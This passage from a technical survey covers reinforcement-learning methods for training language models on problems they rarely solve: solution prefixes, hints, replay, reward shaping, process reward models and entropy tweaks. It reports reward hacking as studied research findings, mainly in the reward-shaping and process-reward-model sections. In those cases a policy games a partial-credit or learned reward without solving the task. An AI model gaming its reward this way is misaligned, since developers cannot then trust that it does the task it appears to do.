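Adding 256 easy problems, which the starting model solved about 30% of the time, lowered pass@16 on the hard set from 32.9% to 23.8%. With a set of still easier problems, which it initially solved about 60% of the time, the model solved even fewer hard problems during training.

Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, which other researchers described in reinforcement learning in 2019. Training first improves the tasks that already earn rewards, and the resulting changes to shared parameters can slow progress on the others. The gradient for each problem scales with its success rate, so an easy problem solved 30% of the time can outweigh a hard one solved 0.6% of the time by about 50 to 1.

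Part of the loss could also come from dilution. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, the hard ones make up a fifth of the prompts, so they get fewer attempts in a run of the same length. A smaller experiment with one hard problem and one easy problem gives more direct evidence of interference. An unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one considerably, while a closely related one did much less harm, even though both were equally easy for the starting model.

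In the star-graph experiments of Prakash and Buvanesh, the easier graphs that helped required the same search as the hard ones. An arbitrary easy competition problem may share little with a hard one, which helps to reconcile the two results. A hard problem with a prefix added is easier and certain to be related to the original. When Qu and colleagues added prefixes to the mixture with 1,000 easy problems, pass@1 on the hard set rose from 2.2% to 14.0%.

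They also tried rewarding the model for solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts, and settings that encourage more varied tokens. Neither helped the model solve more hard problems. The first approach gives failures some of the credit for a success elsewhere in the group. With eight attempts, one success and $k=4$, each failure gets 43% as much reward as the success, which makes the rare success stand out less.

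### Why practice with a prefix transfers

In the 24 puzzle, the success rate is the chance of writing a good first step multiplied by the chance of finishing from there. If practice with the prefix raises the second chance from one in 20 to one in two, the success rate without the prefix rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The model is no more likely to write a good first step, but when it does, it now succeeds half the time, and ordinary training can then reinforce both parts.

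This works only if the model treats a step it wrote much like one given in the prompt. Qu and colleagues argue that reasoning models are more likely to do this because they often restate and recheck earlier steps. An attempt that starts from a prefix may therefore include ideas that the model could also reach from the beginning.

They tested this explanation by changing the instruction so that the model had to continue without repeating or paraphrasing the prefix. Compared with the original instruction, the model solved more problems with the prefix, but its pass@32 without the prefix was lower. In one example about an inequality, the model trained with the original instruction used several ideas from the prefix even when it wasn't given the prefix, while the model trained with the new instruction took a different, shallower route. The result supports the explanation, although the new instruction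 may have changed the model's reasoning in other ways.

### Moving the starting point

The idea of starting near the end of a solution predates POPE. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied it with PPO in a method called R³. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time rarely completes all ten, but it succeeds half the time when only the last step is left. Once it has learned that step, training can move the starting point back by one, so the model again faces only one unfamiliar step. Training time then grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially.

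Performance dropped sharply each time the starting point moved back a stage. Xi and colleagues got better results by mixing five or six starting points throughout training. With Llama2-7B, average accuracy over eight reasoning tasks was 61.5% for ordinary PPO, 62.8% for the staged version and 65.6% for the mixed one.

These tasks don't test cases where success is very rare. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, for example, the model already solved 41.6% after supervised fine-tuning. R³ also gave a small reward for any numerical answer. Without that reward, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50.5% to 44.6%, about the level of ordinary PPO, so the gain depended on a denser reward as well as on the starting points.

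R³ and POPE both need worked solutions. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the model can generate its own. Their method, PrefixRL, samples answers to each hard problem until one is right, then trains on the problem both with and without prefixes of that answer. The model's chance of success was often near zero until the prefix included a key idea, then jumped.

PrefixRL reached a given training reward with half the compute of the best alternative, which fine-tuned the model on the same successes before reinforcement learning. This comparison includes the compute used to find the successes. PrefixRL's final accuracy on the hard training problems, without prefixes, was more than three times as high. Setlur and colleagues also found that training only on problems with prefixes improved results on problems without prefixes, an effect they call back-generalization.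 The model sometimes learned a better strategy than the one in the prefix.

Other methods choose the amount of help during training. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reveals the first part of a solution only after every unaided attempt has failed. The method keeps an answer written with that help only if it scores higher than all the unaided ones, because a partial solution can also mislead the model.

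### Text that the model would hardly ever write

A developer who has a solution could also train the model on it directly. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned on complete solutions, pass@1 was only 2.0% on the hard set and fell from 48.1% to 33.9% on AIME 2025. Fine-tuning on the prefix followed by the model's own successful continuation gave higher scores, 5.1% on the hard set and 38.1% on AIME. But reinforcement learning starting from this second model still made fewer hard problems solvable than POPE did, because the model's answers had become less varied.

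Imitation worked much better in Razin and colleagues' experiments, which used small models with no established way of reasoning to disrupt. Modern reasoning models write long solutions with checks and false starts, which look very different from polished human proofs.

Imitating unfamiliar text produces the largest gradients where the text differs most from what the model would write. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 0.1 when the token has probability 0.9, but 0.999 when it has probability 0.001.

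Importance weighting is the standard correction for text from another source. It multiplies the update by the ratio of the text's probability under the current policy to its probability under the process that produced it. If the tokens of a 400-token solution have a typical probability of 0.3 under the policy, the whole solution has a probability of about $10^{-209}$. If the other process was certain to produce that solution, the ratio is equally small and the solution has no effect. Leaving out the correction keeps the signal but changes the training objective.

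A prefix avoids the largest gradients because the model writes the rest of the answer itself, but what it writes may still depend on the prefix. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, point out that these methods train the model to answer a prompt that it will never see in use. They construct a small example in which the policy that performs best with guidance is useless without it. Setlur and colleagues prove that their objective has no such conflict at its best solution, if one policy could produce all the successful answers from which the prefixes come. The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches that solution.

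Agrawal and colleagues add an importance weight that compares an answer's probability without and with the guidance. If the success rate is $p$ without guidance and $q$ with it, the average weights are

$$\frac{p}{q}\ \text{for successes},\qquad \frac{1-p}{1-q}\ \text{for failures}$$

With $p=0.001$ and $q=0.5$, guided successes keep only 0.2% of their weight on average, while failures count about twice as much. The two parts add up to exactly the original gradient, $p\mu$. The full correction removes the bias but also brings back the small gradient that guidance was meant to avoid. The corrected gradient can still be less noisy, since half the attempts now succeed, provided the weights don't vary too much.

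Their practical method, OC-GRPO, applies the weights token by token instead of multiplying them across the whole answer, which makes the correction inexact but leaves a larger update. Agrawal and colleagues compared it with their own versions of earlier methods on 595 problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed 64 times each, and used the same procedure for two smaller models. One of those earlier methods, BREAD, chooses prefixes from expert solutions during training. The table shows pass@1 in percent, averaged over three benchmarks, and pass@1 on the hard training problems for two of the models.

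| Method | 7B, benchmarks | 3B, benchmarks | 1.5B, benchmarks | 7B, hard set | 3B, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.8 | 23.5 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PrefixRL | 28.4 | 23.4 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| BREAD | 29.5 | 22.7 | 17.5 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| POPE | 30.3 | 24.0 | 17.9 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| OC-GRPO | 31.7 | 25.2 | 19.4 | 6.2 | 1.3 |

POPE's benefit persisted in this separate test with the largest model but almost disappeared with the smaller ones. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that small models transfer less from guided to unguided problems and that the correction matters more for them. Their benchmark results support this, although the two smaller models had only one run each. The correction looks weaker on the hard set, where OC-GRPO with the 3-billion-parameter model learned little more than plain GRPO, while POPE succeeded in nearly five times as many attempts. This would be expected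 if the correction heavily discounts guided successes.

### Learning to write hints

A hint can be vaguer than a prefix and leave more of the solution for the model to work out. HiLL, a method from Xia and colleagues, trains a second model to write hints. When all eight of the first model's attempts at a problem fail, the second model receives the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The first model makes eight new attempts with each valid hint, then trains on the attempts made with the best one.

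The hint writer earns more reward for producing a mixture of successes and failures, and less if the successes depend heavily on the hint. Xia and colleagues measure this dependence, which they call hint reliance, by how much the hint raises the log-probability of a correct answer. Averaged over correct answers, it equals

$$\rho_c=\log\frac{p_h}{p}+D_{\text{KL}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\ge p_h\,e^{-\rho_c}$$

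where $p_h$ is the success rate with the hint, $p$ is the success rate without it, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the hint changes the mix of correct answers. If $p_h=0.5$ and the reliance is 2, the model must already succeed at least 6.8% of the time without the hint.

The same formula limits what hints can do on the hardest problems. If $p$ is one in 10,000 and a hint raises the success rate to one half, the hint's reliance must be at least 8.5, however it is worded. A hint can reach that success rate with low reliance only when the model is already fairly close to solving the problem. In practice, HiLL divides reliance by the length of the answer, so it can still accept a high-reliance hint, but the guarantee no longer applies directly.

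The penalty changed the style of the hints. With the penalty, the hint writer produced an 18-word hint for a problem about the path of a moving intersection point. The hint was to write the point in terms of a parameter and then eliminate the parameter, and the model succeeded 13% of the time with it. Without the penalty, the hint for the same problem was 108 words long and set up most of the algebra, and the model succeeded 38% of the time.

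On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy in mathematics was 41.1% with GRPO, 42.7% with hints but no reliance penalty, and 44.2% with hints and the penalty. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the figures were 21.9%, 23.7% and 24.6%. Each training step with hints took 2.6 times as long as a GRPO step for Qwen and 3.8 times as long for Llama, which failed more often. Xia and colleagues did not give GRPO extra training time to match. They also selected the best checkpoint by accuracy and took the baseline scores from another study, so small differences between methods are uncertain.

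### Naming a strategy

*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses hints that don't require a solution. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, suggests two techniques for each problem, such as "Pythagorean theorem", and nobody checks whether they are relevant. Each attempt gets one of the suggestions or, half the time, none.

NudgeRL also trains the model to give the successful answers when the prompt contains no suggestion. *Beacon* (2026), which trains models to reason about images with tools, similarly deletes the hint from the prompt before computing the update. Both methods train on the prompt the model will receive in use, but the answers still come from a different distribution than the model would produce without the hints.

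With Qwen3-4B-Instruct and eight attempts per problem, NudgeRL averaged 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO averaged 45.4% with eight attempts, 48.7% with 32 and 45.1% with 64. The drop at 64 suggests that GRPO's results vary for reasons other than the number of attempts, so NudgeRL's narrow lead over GRPO with 32 attempts is weak evidence that it is more accurate. Its advantage in efficiency is clearer, since it used about a fifth as many tokens and about a third as much training compute as GRPO with 32 attempts.

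Random suggestions worked better than the highest-ranked ones, apparently because they led to more varied attempts. In one geometry problem, a suggestion helped the model use the shoelace formula, which GRPO had sampled only once, to find a polygon's area from its corners. This approach can help when the model knows a technique but rarely tries it. Lee and colleagues did not restrict their training to problems that the model almost never solved, so their results provide little evidence of how far the approach extends to such problems.

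### Letting an expert narrow the choice of tokens

*When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PICO, which guides the model token by token, but only when all eight attempts at a problem fail. A teacher model, given an expert solution, then helps write one more answer, while the model in training, the student, receives only the original prompt.

At each position, the system keeps only tokens that both models rank highly and samples from them in proportion to the student's probabilities. Suppose the student gives +, − and × probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10, and the teacher's top choices include only − and ×. The system then picks − about 71% of the time and × about 29%. If $Z$ is the share of the student's probability that remains, here 0.35, the distance from the student's own distribution is

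$$D_{\text{KL}}=-\log Z$$

PICO sets a minimum for the remaining share, $Z$. If $Z$ is below the minimum, PICO admits more of the teacher's choices, and if $Z$ is still too small, the student chooses alone. If the finished answer is correct, it replaces one of the eight failures. This gave up to 80% of all-fail groups a correct answer.

Small changes to each token's probability compound over a long answer. If $Z$ were 0.95 at each of 1,000 positions, the student would be about $10^{22}$ times less likely than the joint system to write the same answer. PICO therefore corrects the probability ratio one token at a time, as OC-GRPO does, instead of across the whole answer.

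Tests on Qwen3-4B-Base show the trade-off between the quality of the extra answer and its closeness to the student. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.7 |
| Teacher writes the extra answer alone | 33.8 |
| Joint answer, teacher's top 5 tokens | 34.3 |
| Joint answer, teacher's top 10 tokens | 35.9 |
| Joint answer, teacher's top 20 tokens | 35.3 |
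| Full PICO | 37.2 |
| PICO without the probability correction | 35.3 |

Answers written by the teacher alone helped least. Allowing more of the teacher's candidate tokens kept the answer closer to the student's usual output, but allowing too many weakened the guidance.

The teacher here, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had more training than the student, so some of the gain may come from the teacher's general ability instead of the expert solutions. Wang and colleagues' tests on agents avoid this problem because the student and teacher started as the same model. Average success on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, two simulated environments where the model completes tasks through text commands, rose from 67.5% with GRPO to 74.3% with PICO.

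*Agent-G²* (2026) notes that researchers had tested hint methods almost entirely on mathematics. Its method gives agents an expert's opening actions and varies the number of actions from task to task, using the results of earlier attempts to choose a suitable range.

### Replaying earlier successes

Standard PPO discards a rare success soon after using it, and the model may drift away from that success before it finds another. A replay buffer stores the success so that training can reuse it. Edward Hu and colleagues used one to hold the seed solutions in their arithmetic experiments.

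Methods differ in when and how they replay stored successes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes ARPO, which uses a stored success when every new attempt at a task scores zero. The stored success then gets the advantage it would have if the model had just found it. RLEP mixes successes from earlier runs into every update. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) adds a separate training term for stored successes and can prioritize particular prompts.

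A stored success is usually closer to what the model would write than a human solution is, because some version of the model wrote it. But the match gets worse as training changes the policy, and replaying a few answers too often becomes a form of imitation.

In *Improving RL Exploration for LLM Reasoning through Retrospective Replay*, Dou, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduce RRL, a method that also stores promising partial answers, even from failed attempts. They argue that early in training a model often has a good idea but makes a mistake later, and PPO then discourages the whole attempt. RRL uses PPO's critic to find the point in each answer with the highest predicted reward. Later in training, when the model is more capable, the model tries again from that point. If the original attempt was wrong, RRL also stores the most promising point in a known solution.

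On the programming problems of APPS+, RRL solved 35.2%, compared with 31.7% for ordinary PPO. On the hardest group, the type of partial answer mattered more:

| Training | All problems (%) | Competition problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.7 | 5.0 |
| RRL, partial answers from the model only | 34.2 | 5.7 |
| RRL, partial answers from known solutions only | 34.5 | 6.4 |
| RRL, both | 35.2 | 7.9 |

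The model's own partial answers helped overall, but only slightly on competition problems. One likely reason is that a critic trained mostly on failures estimates the value of partial solutions poorly. RRL also made modest gains in mathematics, scoring 1.9 points higher than PPO on GSM8K and 1.0 higher on the harder MATH dataset.

### What each method needs

| Method | Extra information | How it stays close to the model's own behavior |
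|---|---|---|
| POPE | Known solutions | Short prefixes, mixed with unaided attempts |
| R³ | Worked solutions | Starting points that extend back to the beginning |
| PrefixRL | One success per problem | No training on the prefix itself |
| HiLL | Reference solutions and a hint writer | A penalty for hints that answers depend on |
| NudgeRL | Names of possible techniques | Half the attempts have no suggestion |
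| PICO | Expert solutions and a teacher that uses the same tokens | Only tokens that both models rank highly |
| RRL | A useful critic and, for best results, known solutions | The model writes the continuation itself |
| Replay of whole answers | At least one stored success | Answers from earlier versions of the model |

Many mathematics training sets include solutions, so POPE is often practical there. For a new research problem or a long software task, a developer may have a checker but no solution, and a stronger model may also fail to produce one.

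PrefixRL is then the most useful of these methods, if the model can succeed at all. At a success rate of one in 10,000, the developer has to run the long search only once and can then train from the success's prefixes many times. Ordinary training with eight attempts per visit to the problem would find a success about once in 1,250 visits and use it for a single update. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) favors reusing the model's own successes on the grounds that the starting model already has enough reasoning ability. That can be true only of problems where sampling eventually finds a success.

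If sampling finds no successes, a developer can still suggest techniques or train on related easier problems, but neither guarantees a first success. Qu and colleagues expect solution prefixes to fail when the model lacks the knowledge to understand or continue them. In that case, the model may have to learn directly from the solutions, despite the damage imitation did in their experiments.

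## Trials of denser rewards, re-weighted failures and exploration bonuses

Many tasks come with a checker but no worked solution, so a developer can't supply prefixes or reliable hints. Nearly all the data then consists of failed attempts. The developer can score the steps within those attempts, change how much failures count in the update, or reward the model for trying unusual answers. Some of these methods produce an update even when every attempt fails, but that update may not move the model toward a correct answer.

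### When extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding reward for partial progress is called reward shaping. Its main danger is that the model may learn to collect the extra reward instead of solving the task. Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to avoid this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The developer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, that rates how promising each state is. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Each step then earns the extra reward

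$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

They proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged for any choice of potential. With $\gamma=1$ and a potential of zero once the answer ends, the reason is easy to see, because the extra rewards for an answer of $T$ tokens add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

All answers to a prompt start from the same state, so their totals all shift by the same constant.

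Ordinary partial credit has no such guarantee. Suppose a developer training a model on the 24 puzzle assigns a value of 0.3 to the state where the model has worked out 7 − 8 ÷ 8 = 6 and still has the 4 left to use. Ordinary partial credit adds 0.3 to the reward every time the model reaches that state. Potential-based shaping also adds 0.3 on arrival, but subtracts it when the model starts over or finishes.

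| Answer | Checker's score | Total with ordinary partial credit | Total with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches 6, then multiplies by 4 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Reaches 6, then adds 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Reaches 6 and starts over, five times | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Reaches 6 five times, then multiplies by 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

With ordinary partial credit, five abandoned attempts earn more reward than a direct solution, and the highest-reward policy repeats the same step as often as it can before solving the puzzle.

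In the last column, every failure has a total of 0, so GRPO, which compares totals, still learns nothing from an all-fail group. PPO can benefit if it assigns credit step by step. Suppose the critic predicts 0 everywhere. For the answer that reaches 6 and then adds 4, $\lambda=0$ gives the step that reached 6 an advantage of +0.3 and the final step −0.3, which correctly locates the mistake. At $\lambda=1$, each token's advantage is $-\Phi(s_t)$, which is fixed before the model chooses the token, so it acts as a baseline and favors no choice on average. Li and Shi (2026) point out in *RLVP* that the theorem identifies which rewards are safe, but not which of them are useful.

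### Checkable steps in proofs and agent tasks

Li and Shi want to train agents for work such as making phone calls, where each attempt is expensive and hard to undo. Their method, RLVP, keeps the final score and adds an ordinary program that checks every action. The program penalizes verified mistakes, such as destructive commands, and credits verified progress. Each penalty or credit applies to the tokens of the action that caused it.

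GRPO can learn from the second signal only if it differs between attempts. If $O$ is the final score, $E$ is an attempt's total from the second signal and $\beta$ is its weight, the variance within a group is

$$\text{Var}(O+\beta E)=\text{Var}(O)+\beta^2\,\text{Var}(E)+2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O,E)$$

In an all-fail group, the first and last terms are zero, so only variation in $E$ remains.

Formal theorem proving suits this method because a proof checker can count the goals that remain after each step. Li and Shi tested it on algebra problems from the miniF2F benchmark, rewarding every reduction in that count. They ran each version five times, and the averages leave out runs that diverged. Muon and AdamW are optimizers.

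| Model and optimizer | Reward | Iterations to 90% success | Diverged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, Muon | Final score only | 7.0 | 1 |
| 4 billion parameters, Muon | With progress credit | 4.4 | 0 |
| 30 billion parameters, Muon | Final score only | 8.5 | 3 |
| 30 billion parameters, Muon | With progress credit | 5.4 | 0 |
| 30 billion parameters, AdamW | Final score only | 19.2 | 0 |

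With the same optimizer, progress credit cut the number of iterations by a little over a third and prevented divergence. Without it, about 16 of 40 iterations in each run produced no learning signal because every attempt failed. But successes can't have been extremely rare, because the stable Muon runs reached 90% in an average of 7.0 or 8.5 iterations using only the final score. The experiment therefore measures how much progress credit speeds up learning, but doesn't show that it can produce a first success.

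Li and Shi call this credit a potential, but the 1999 theorem does not cover it, because a failed proof keeps the credit it earned. Keeping that credit is also why the method works in groups where every attempt fails. In principle, a model could exploit it by splitting a goal in two and collecting credit for closing both. In these runs, success reached nearly 100%, so the model did not settle for collecting credit. Rewarding general good habits, such as reading a file before changing it, is less direct, and it did limit performance once the model had mastered the task.

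Progress credit had no effect on software repair. Li and Shi based it on the share of hidden tests a program passed, but no attempt passed any, so every attempt earned the same credit. They recommend sampling a few attempts before training to see whether the credit varies. Partial test scores did get training started on one family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the model could write programs that passed some of the tests.

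Penalties vary more reliably because models make mistakes often. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, a penalty for destructive actions provided frequent feedback and reduced those actions from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode. However, it did not help the 4-billion-parameter model finish the tasks. The model completed about 10% of them with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

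A penalty can make success less likely. When Li and Shi removed the reward for success and kept only the penalty, success fell to zero in every run, because doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid penalties. The same incentive arises when every attempt in a group fails, because the final score then contributes nothing to the update. To counter this, Li and Shi pair each penalty with a credit for the correct alternative and start training with a few demonstrations.

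### A process reward model for all-fail groups

No program can check each step of most written reasoning, so developers can train a process reward model (PRM) to score the steps, using examples of good and bad reasoning. The usual objection is reward hacking, in which the policy learns to write text that the PRM overrates. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured this problem and tried to limit it by using the PRM only when the checker gives no signal.

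Their method samples eight attempts per problem. If the results are mixed, it applies ordinary GRPO. If all eight attempts are correct, it makes no reward-based update. If all eight fail, it uses the PRM's scores. For step $j$ of attempt $i$, it adds up the score of that step and all later ones, then compares the sum with the others in the group:

$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k\ge j} r_{i,k},\qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

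where $r_{i,k}$ is the PRM's score for step $k$, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the sums. Suppose two failed attempts have three steps each, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for one and 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 for the other. The advantages are +1.7, +0.3 and −1.0 for the first attempt, and +0.7, −0.7 and −1.0 for the second. The better second step now has a positive advantage and the worse one a negative advantage, even though both attempts failed.

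Using the PRM only on groups in which every response failed made a large difference. The table gives the average of the published scores on six mathematics benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| How the PRM's scores enter training | Used on every problem | Used only when all attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7 | 27.8 |

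Plain GRPO averaged 24.8, and Dr. GRPO, which omits the standard deviation, averaged 26.6. About two-thirds of VeriGate's three-point lead over GRPO came from one benchmark, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.0 to 43.6.

To study reward hacking, Agrawal, Liu and Huang trained on problems where every attempt still failed after one epoch of GRPO. When the PRM's score for the whole answer was the only reward, that score rose quickly while the checker's reward stayed almost flat. They also judged the results with a second PRM that was not used in training.

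| Average score from | PRM score as the only reward | VeriGate |
|---|---|---|
| The PRM used in training | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| A second PRM | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| The checker | 0.017 | 0.016 |

The model trained only on the PRM's score did well with that PRM but badly with the independent one, which is strong evidence of reward hacking. VeriGate's answers scored better with the independent PRM, so its reasoning may have improved. But the checker's reward was equally low for both methods, and on the hard problems it stayed close to zero with VeriGate, as it did with plain GRPO.

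Training on these hard problems did affect performance elsewhere. After training on 2,969 hard problems from MATH, VeriGate averaged 24.7 on the six benchmarks and GRPO averaged 14.9. This comparison alone can't show whether VeriGate improved the model or GRPO damaged it. Using the PRM's score as the only reward also averaged 23.4, despite the hacking.

VeriGate relies on the PRM most where the PRM is least accurate. The PRM's scores agreed reasonably well with correctness on MATH problems but much less well on harder collections, where many correct solutions got low scores. The protection against hacking is also incomplete. Agrawal, Liu and Huang prove that the advantages don't change if a writing style shifts all the sums for a problem by the same amount. But a style that adds 0.1 to the score of every step raises the sum at the first of ten steps by 1.0 and the sum at the last by only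 0.1, so the advantages change. Adding steps also raises the earlier sums, and the hacked answers in their experiments were longer and had more steps.

Detailed step scores also failed in Prakash and Buvanesh's star-graph experiments, where the success rate stayed at zero with progress rewards from stronger models.

### Shrinking the updates from failures

Some developers keep the binary reward but reduce the influence of failures. When successes are rare, most attempts in a group with both successes and failures have negative advantages. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) argue in *HPO* that these failures can suppress partly useful reasoning. Their method, hysteretic policy optimization (HPO), multiplies negative advantages by a factor $w$ between 0 and 1 and leaves positive ones unchanged. It also divides the loss by the average length of the answers in the batch, whereas GRPO divides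 each answer's loss by that answer's length, which favors short successes and penalizes long failures less.

They tested different factors on TeleLogs, a task in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model diagnoses faults in a 5G network from its measurements.

| Method | Final reward | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HPO, w = 0 (successes only) | 0.71 | 16 |
| HPO, w = 0.2 | 0.77 | 225 |
| HPO, w = 0.4 | 0.76 | 471 |
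| HPO, w = 0.6 | 0.83 | 653 |
| HPO, w = 0.8 | 0.82 | 715 |
| HPO, w = 1 (failures at full weight) | 0.72 | 696 |
| Adaptive HPO | 0.84 | 686 |
| GRPO | 0.73 | 729 |

Training on successes alone reduced the answers to short guesses, but the guesses earned almost as much reward as the long answers GRPO produced. This collapse may be especially likely on tasks where short guesses often succeed. In mathematics, RAFT, which also trains only on successes, improved models a lot.

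The explanation based on the number of failures is incomplete. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is +0.875 and each failure's is −0.125, so the seven failures together balance the success. With $w=0.6$, the failures add up to only −0.525. An ordinary update therefore pushes wording shared by all eight attempts up and down equally, while HPO pushes it up overall. This may steady training when the habits shared by successes and failures are useful, but it would also reinforce bad ones.

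The adaptive version sets $w$ to the ratio of positive to negative advantages in the batch, limited to between 0.4 and 1. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the ratio is 0.14, so $w$ is set to 0.4. Under this rule, $w$ stays at 0.4 until positive advantages make up about 29% of the nonzero ones, so in the sparsest phase adaptive HPO is the same as HPO with a fixed factor of 0.4.

Sana and colleagues also tested Countdown, a more general version of the 24 puzzle in which the target varies. With four numbers, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved 54% of the puzzles after 200 steps of adaptive HPO and 40% after 200 steps of GRPO, but both reached 58% after 1,000 steps. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adaptive HPO was still ahead after 1,000 steps, with 65% against 58%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had the lowest success rate, and with it adaptive HPO was behind GRPO at 200 steps,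 with 17% against 19%, but ahead at 1,000, with 23% against 20%. These tests don't show that the benefit grows as successes become rarer.

HPO does not help when every response in a group fails, because the advantages are then zero whatever factor they are multiplied by. The maximum-likelihood method of Tajwar and colleagues gives rare successes more weight instead of giving failures less, and it does not help with these groups either.

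### Using entropy to learn from uniform groups

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, do train on uniform groups, where every attempt has the same result. Such groups made up between 30% and 99% of each batch in their runs. Their method, RL-ZVP, gives each token an advantage based on its entropy $H_t$, which measures how uncertain the model was when it chose that token:

$$A_t=\begin{cases}c\,H_t & \text{if every attempt succeeded}\\ -c\,(H_{\max}-H_t) & \text{if every attempt failed}\end{cases}$$

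Here $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy in the answer, and $c$ is a hyperparameter. With $c=0.1$ and $H_{\max}=3$, a nearly certain token with an entropy of 0.1 in a failed answer gets an advantage of −0.29, while the most uncertain token gets 0. The idea is that uncertain tokens often mark choices between lines of reasoning, and the model should stay free to revisit those choices.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model initially solved fewer than 5% of the problems in each batch. GRPO's accuracy dropped sharply during the first 200 steps, while RL-ZVP's rose steadily. RL-ZVP finished 5.2 points ahead of GRPO on average across six mathematics benchmarks. It also beat dynamic sampling on average, even when dynamic sampling used three to five times as many attempts.

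Tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model show which parts mattered. The scores are average accuracies on three benchmarks.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full RL-ZVP | 49.9 |
| Without all-fail groups | 47.8 |
| Without all-correct groups | 47.3 |
| Advantages of +1 and −1 instead of entropy | 46.9 |
| GRPO | 46.8 |

All-fail groups contributed about two points, but the method is sensitive to $c$. Accuracy was 46.8% at $c=0.05$ and 45.8% at $c=0.3$, so a poor choice of $c$ removes the whole gain. The results have no error ranges.

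The model probably did not learn from the failures what to do differently. When success is rare, giving every token of every failure an advantage of −1 produces an average update close to zero, which fits the lack of benefit from that version. Weighting by entropy does not change this much, because the entropy $H_t$ at a position is fixed before the model draws the token. It therefore acts as a baseline and favors no token on average.

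The remaining push comes from $H_{\max}$ and the length by which GRPO divides the loss, both of which depend on the rest of the answer. By this calculation, all-fail groups push the model toward longer answers with lower peak uncertainty, whether or not those answers are closer to correct. Le and colleagues observed longer answers and falling entropy, although other groups also contributed to those updates. Longer reasoning could explain part of the gain, since their smaller GRPO model often began a short solution immediately.

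### More random tokens

Exploration methods are meant to change which attempts the model makes. The simplest is the entropy bonus, which Qu and colleagues tested together with a KL penalty on their set of hard mathematics problems. The model could solve about the same share of problems at least once in eight attempts as with ordinary training. Entropy rose out of control early in the run and never came back down.

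They then removed the bonus and raised PPO's upper clipping limit, so that unlikely tokens in a rare success could gain more probability in one update. This also increased entropy without making more problems solvable. The results depended strongly on the limit, so a better value may exist.

Extra randomness can lower the success rate on problems with long solutions. Suppose a solution has 4,000 tokens and requires one unusual idea. An entropy bonus makes that idea ten times as likely, but it also adds a 0.1% chance at every token of an error that ruins the solution. Only $0.999^{4000}$, or about 1.8%, of otherwise correct solutions avoid such an error, so the overall success rate falls more than fivefold.

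Entropy behaves differently when successes are common. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that it falls mainly because of tokens with positive advantages, and that re-weighting those tokens can control it. Qu and colleagues attribute the rise in entropy on the hard problems to updates on rare successes. Different starting probabilities could explain both results. In a choice between two tokens, raising the probability of one from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.20, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the entropy from 0.06 to 0.10.

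This also helps reconcile the failure on hard problems with better results elsewhere. A higher clipping limit helped in *DAPO* and *VAPO*, where the models already solved many of their training problems. Extra randomness can keep such models using several working approaches. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, which adjusts the temperature for each prompt, reports especially strong gains on benchmarks that are less affected by data contamination, so memorized answers probably don't explain the gains. When a model has no working approach, general randomness finds one inefficiently. Razin and colleagues' results with much smaller models also suggest this.

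### Rewards for novelty

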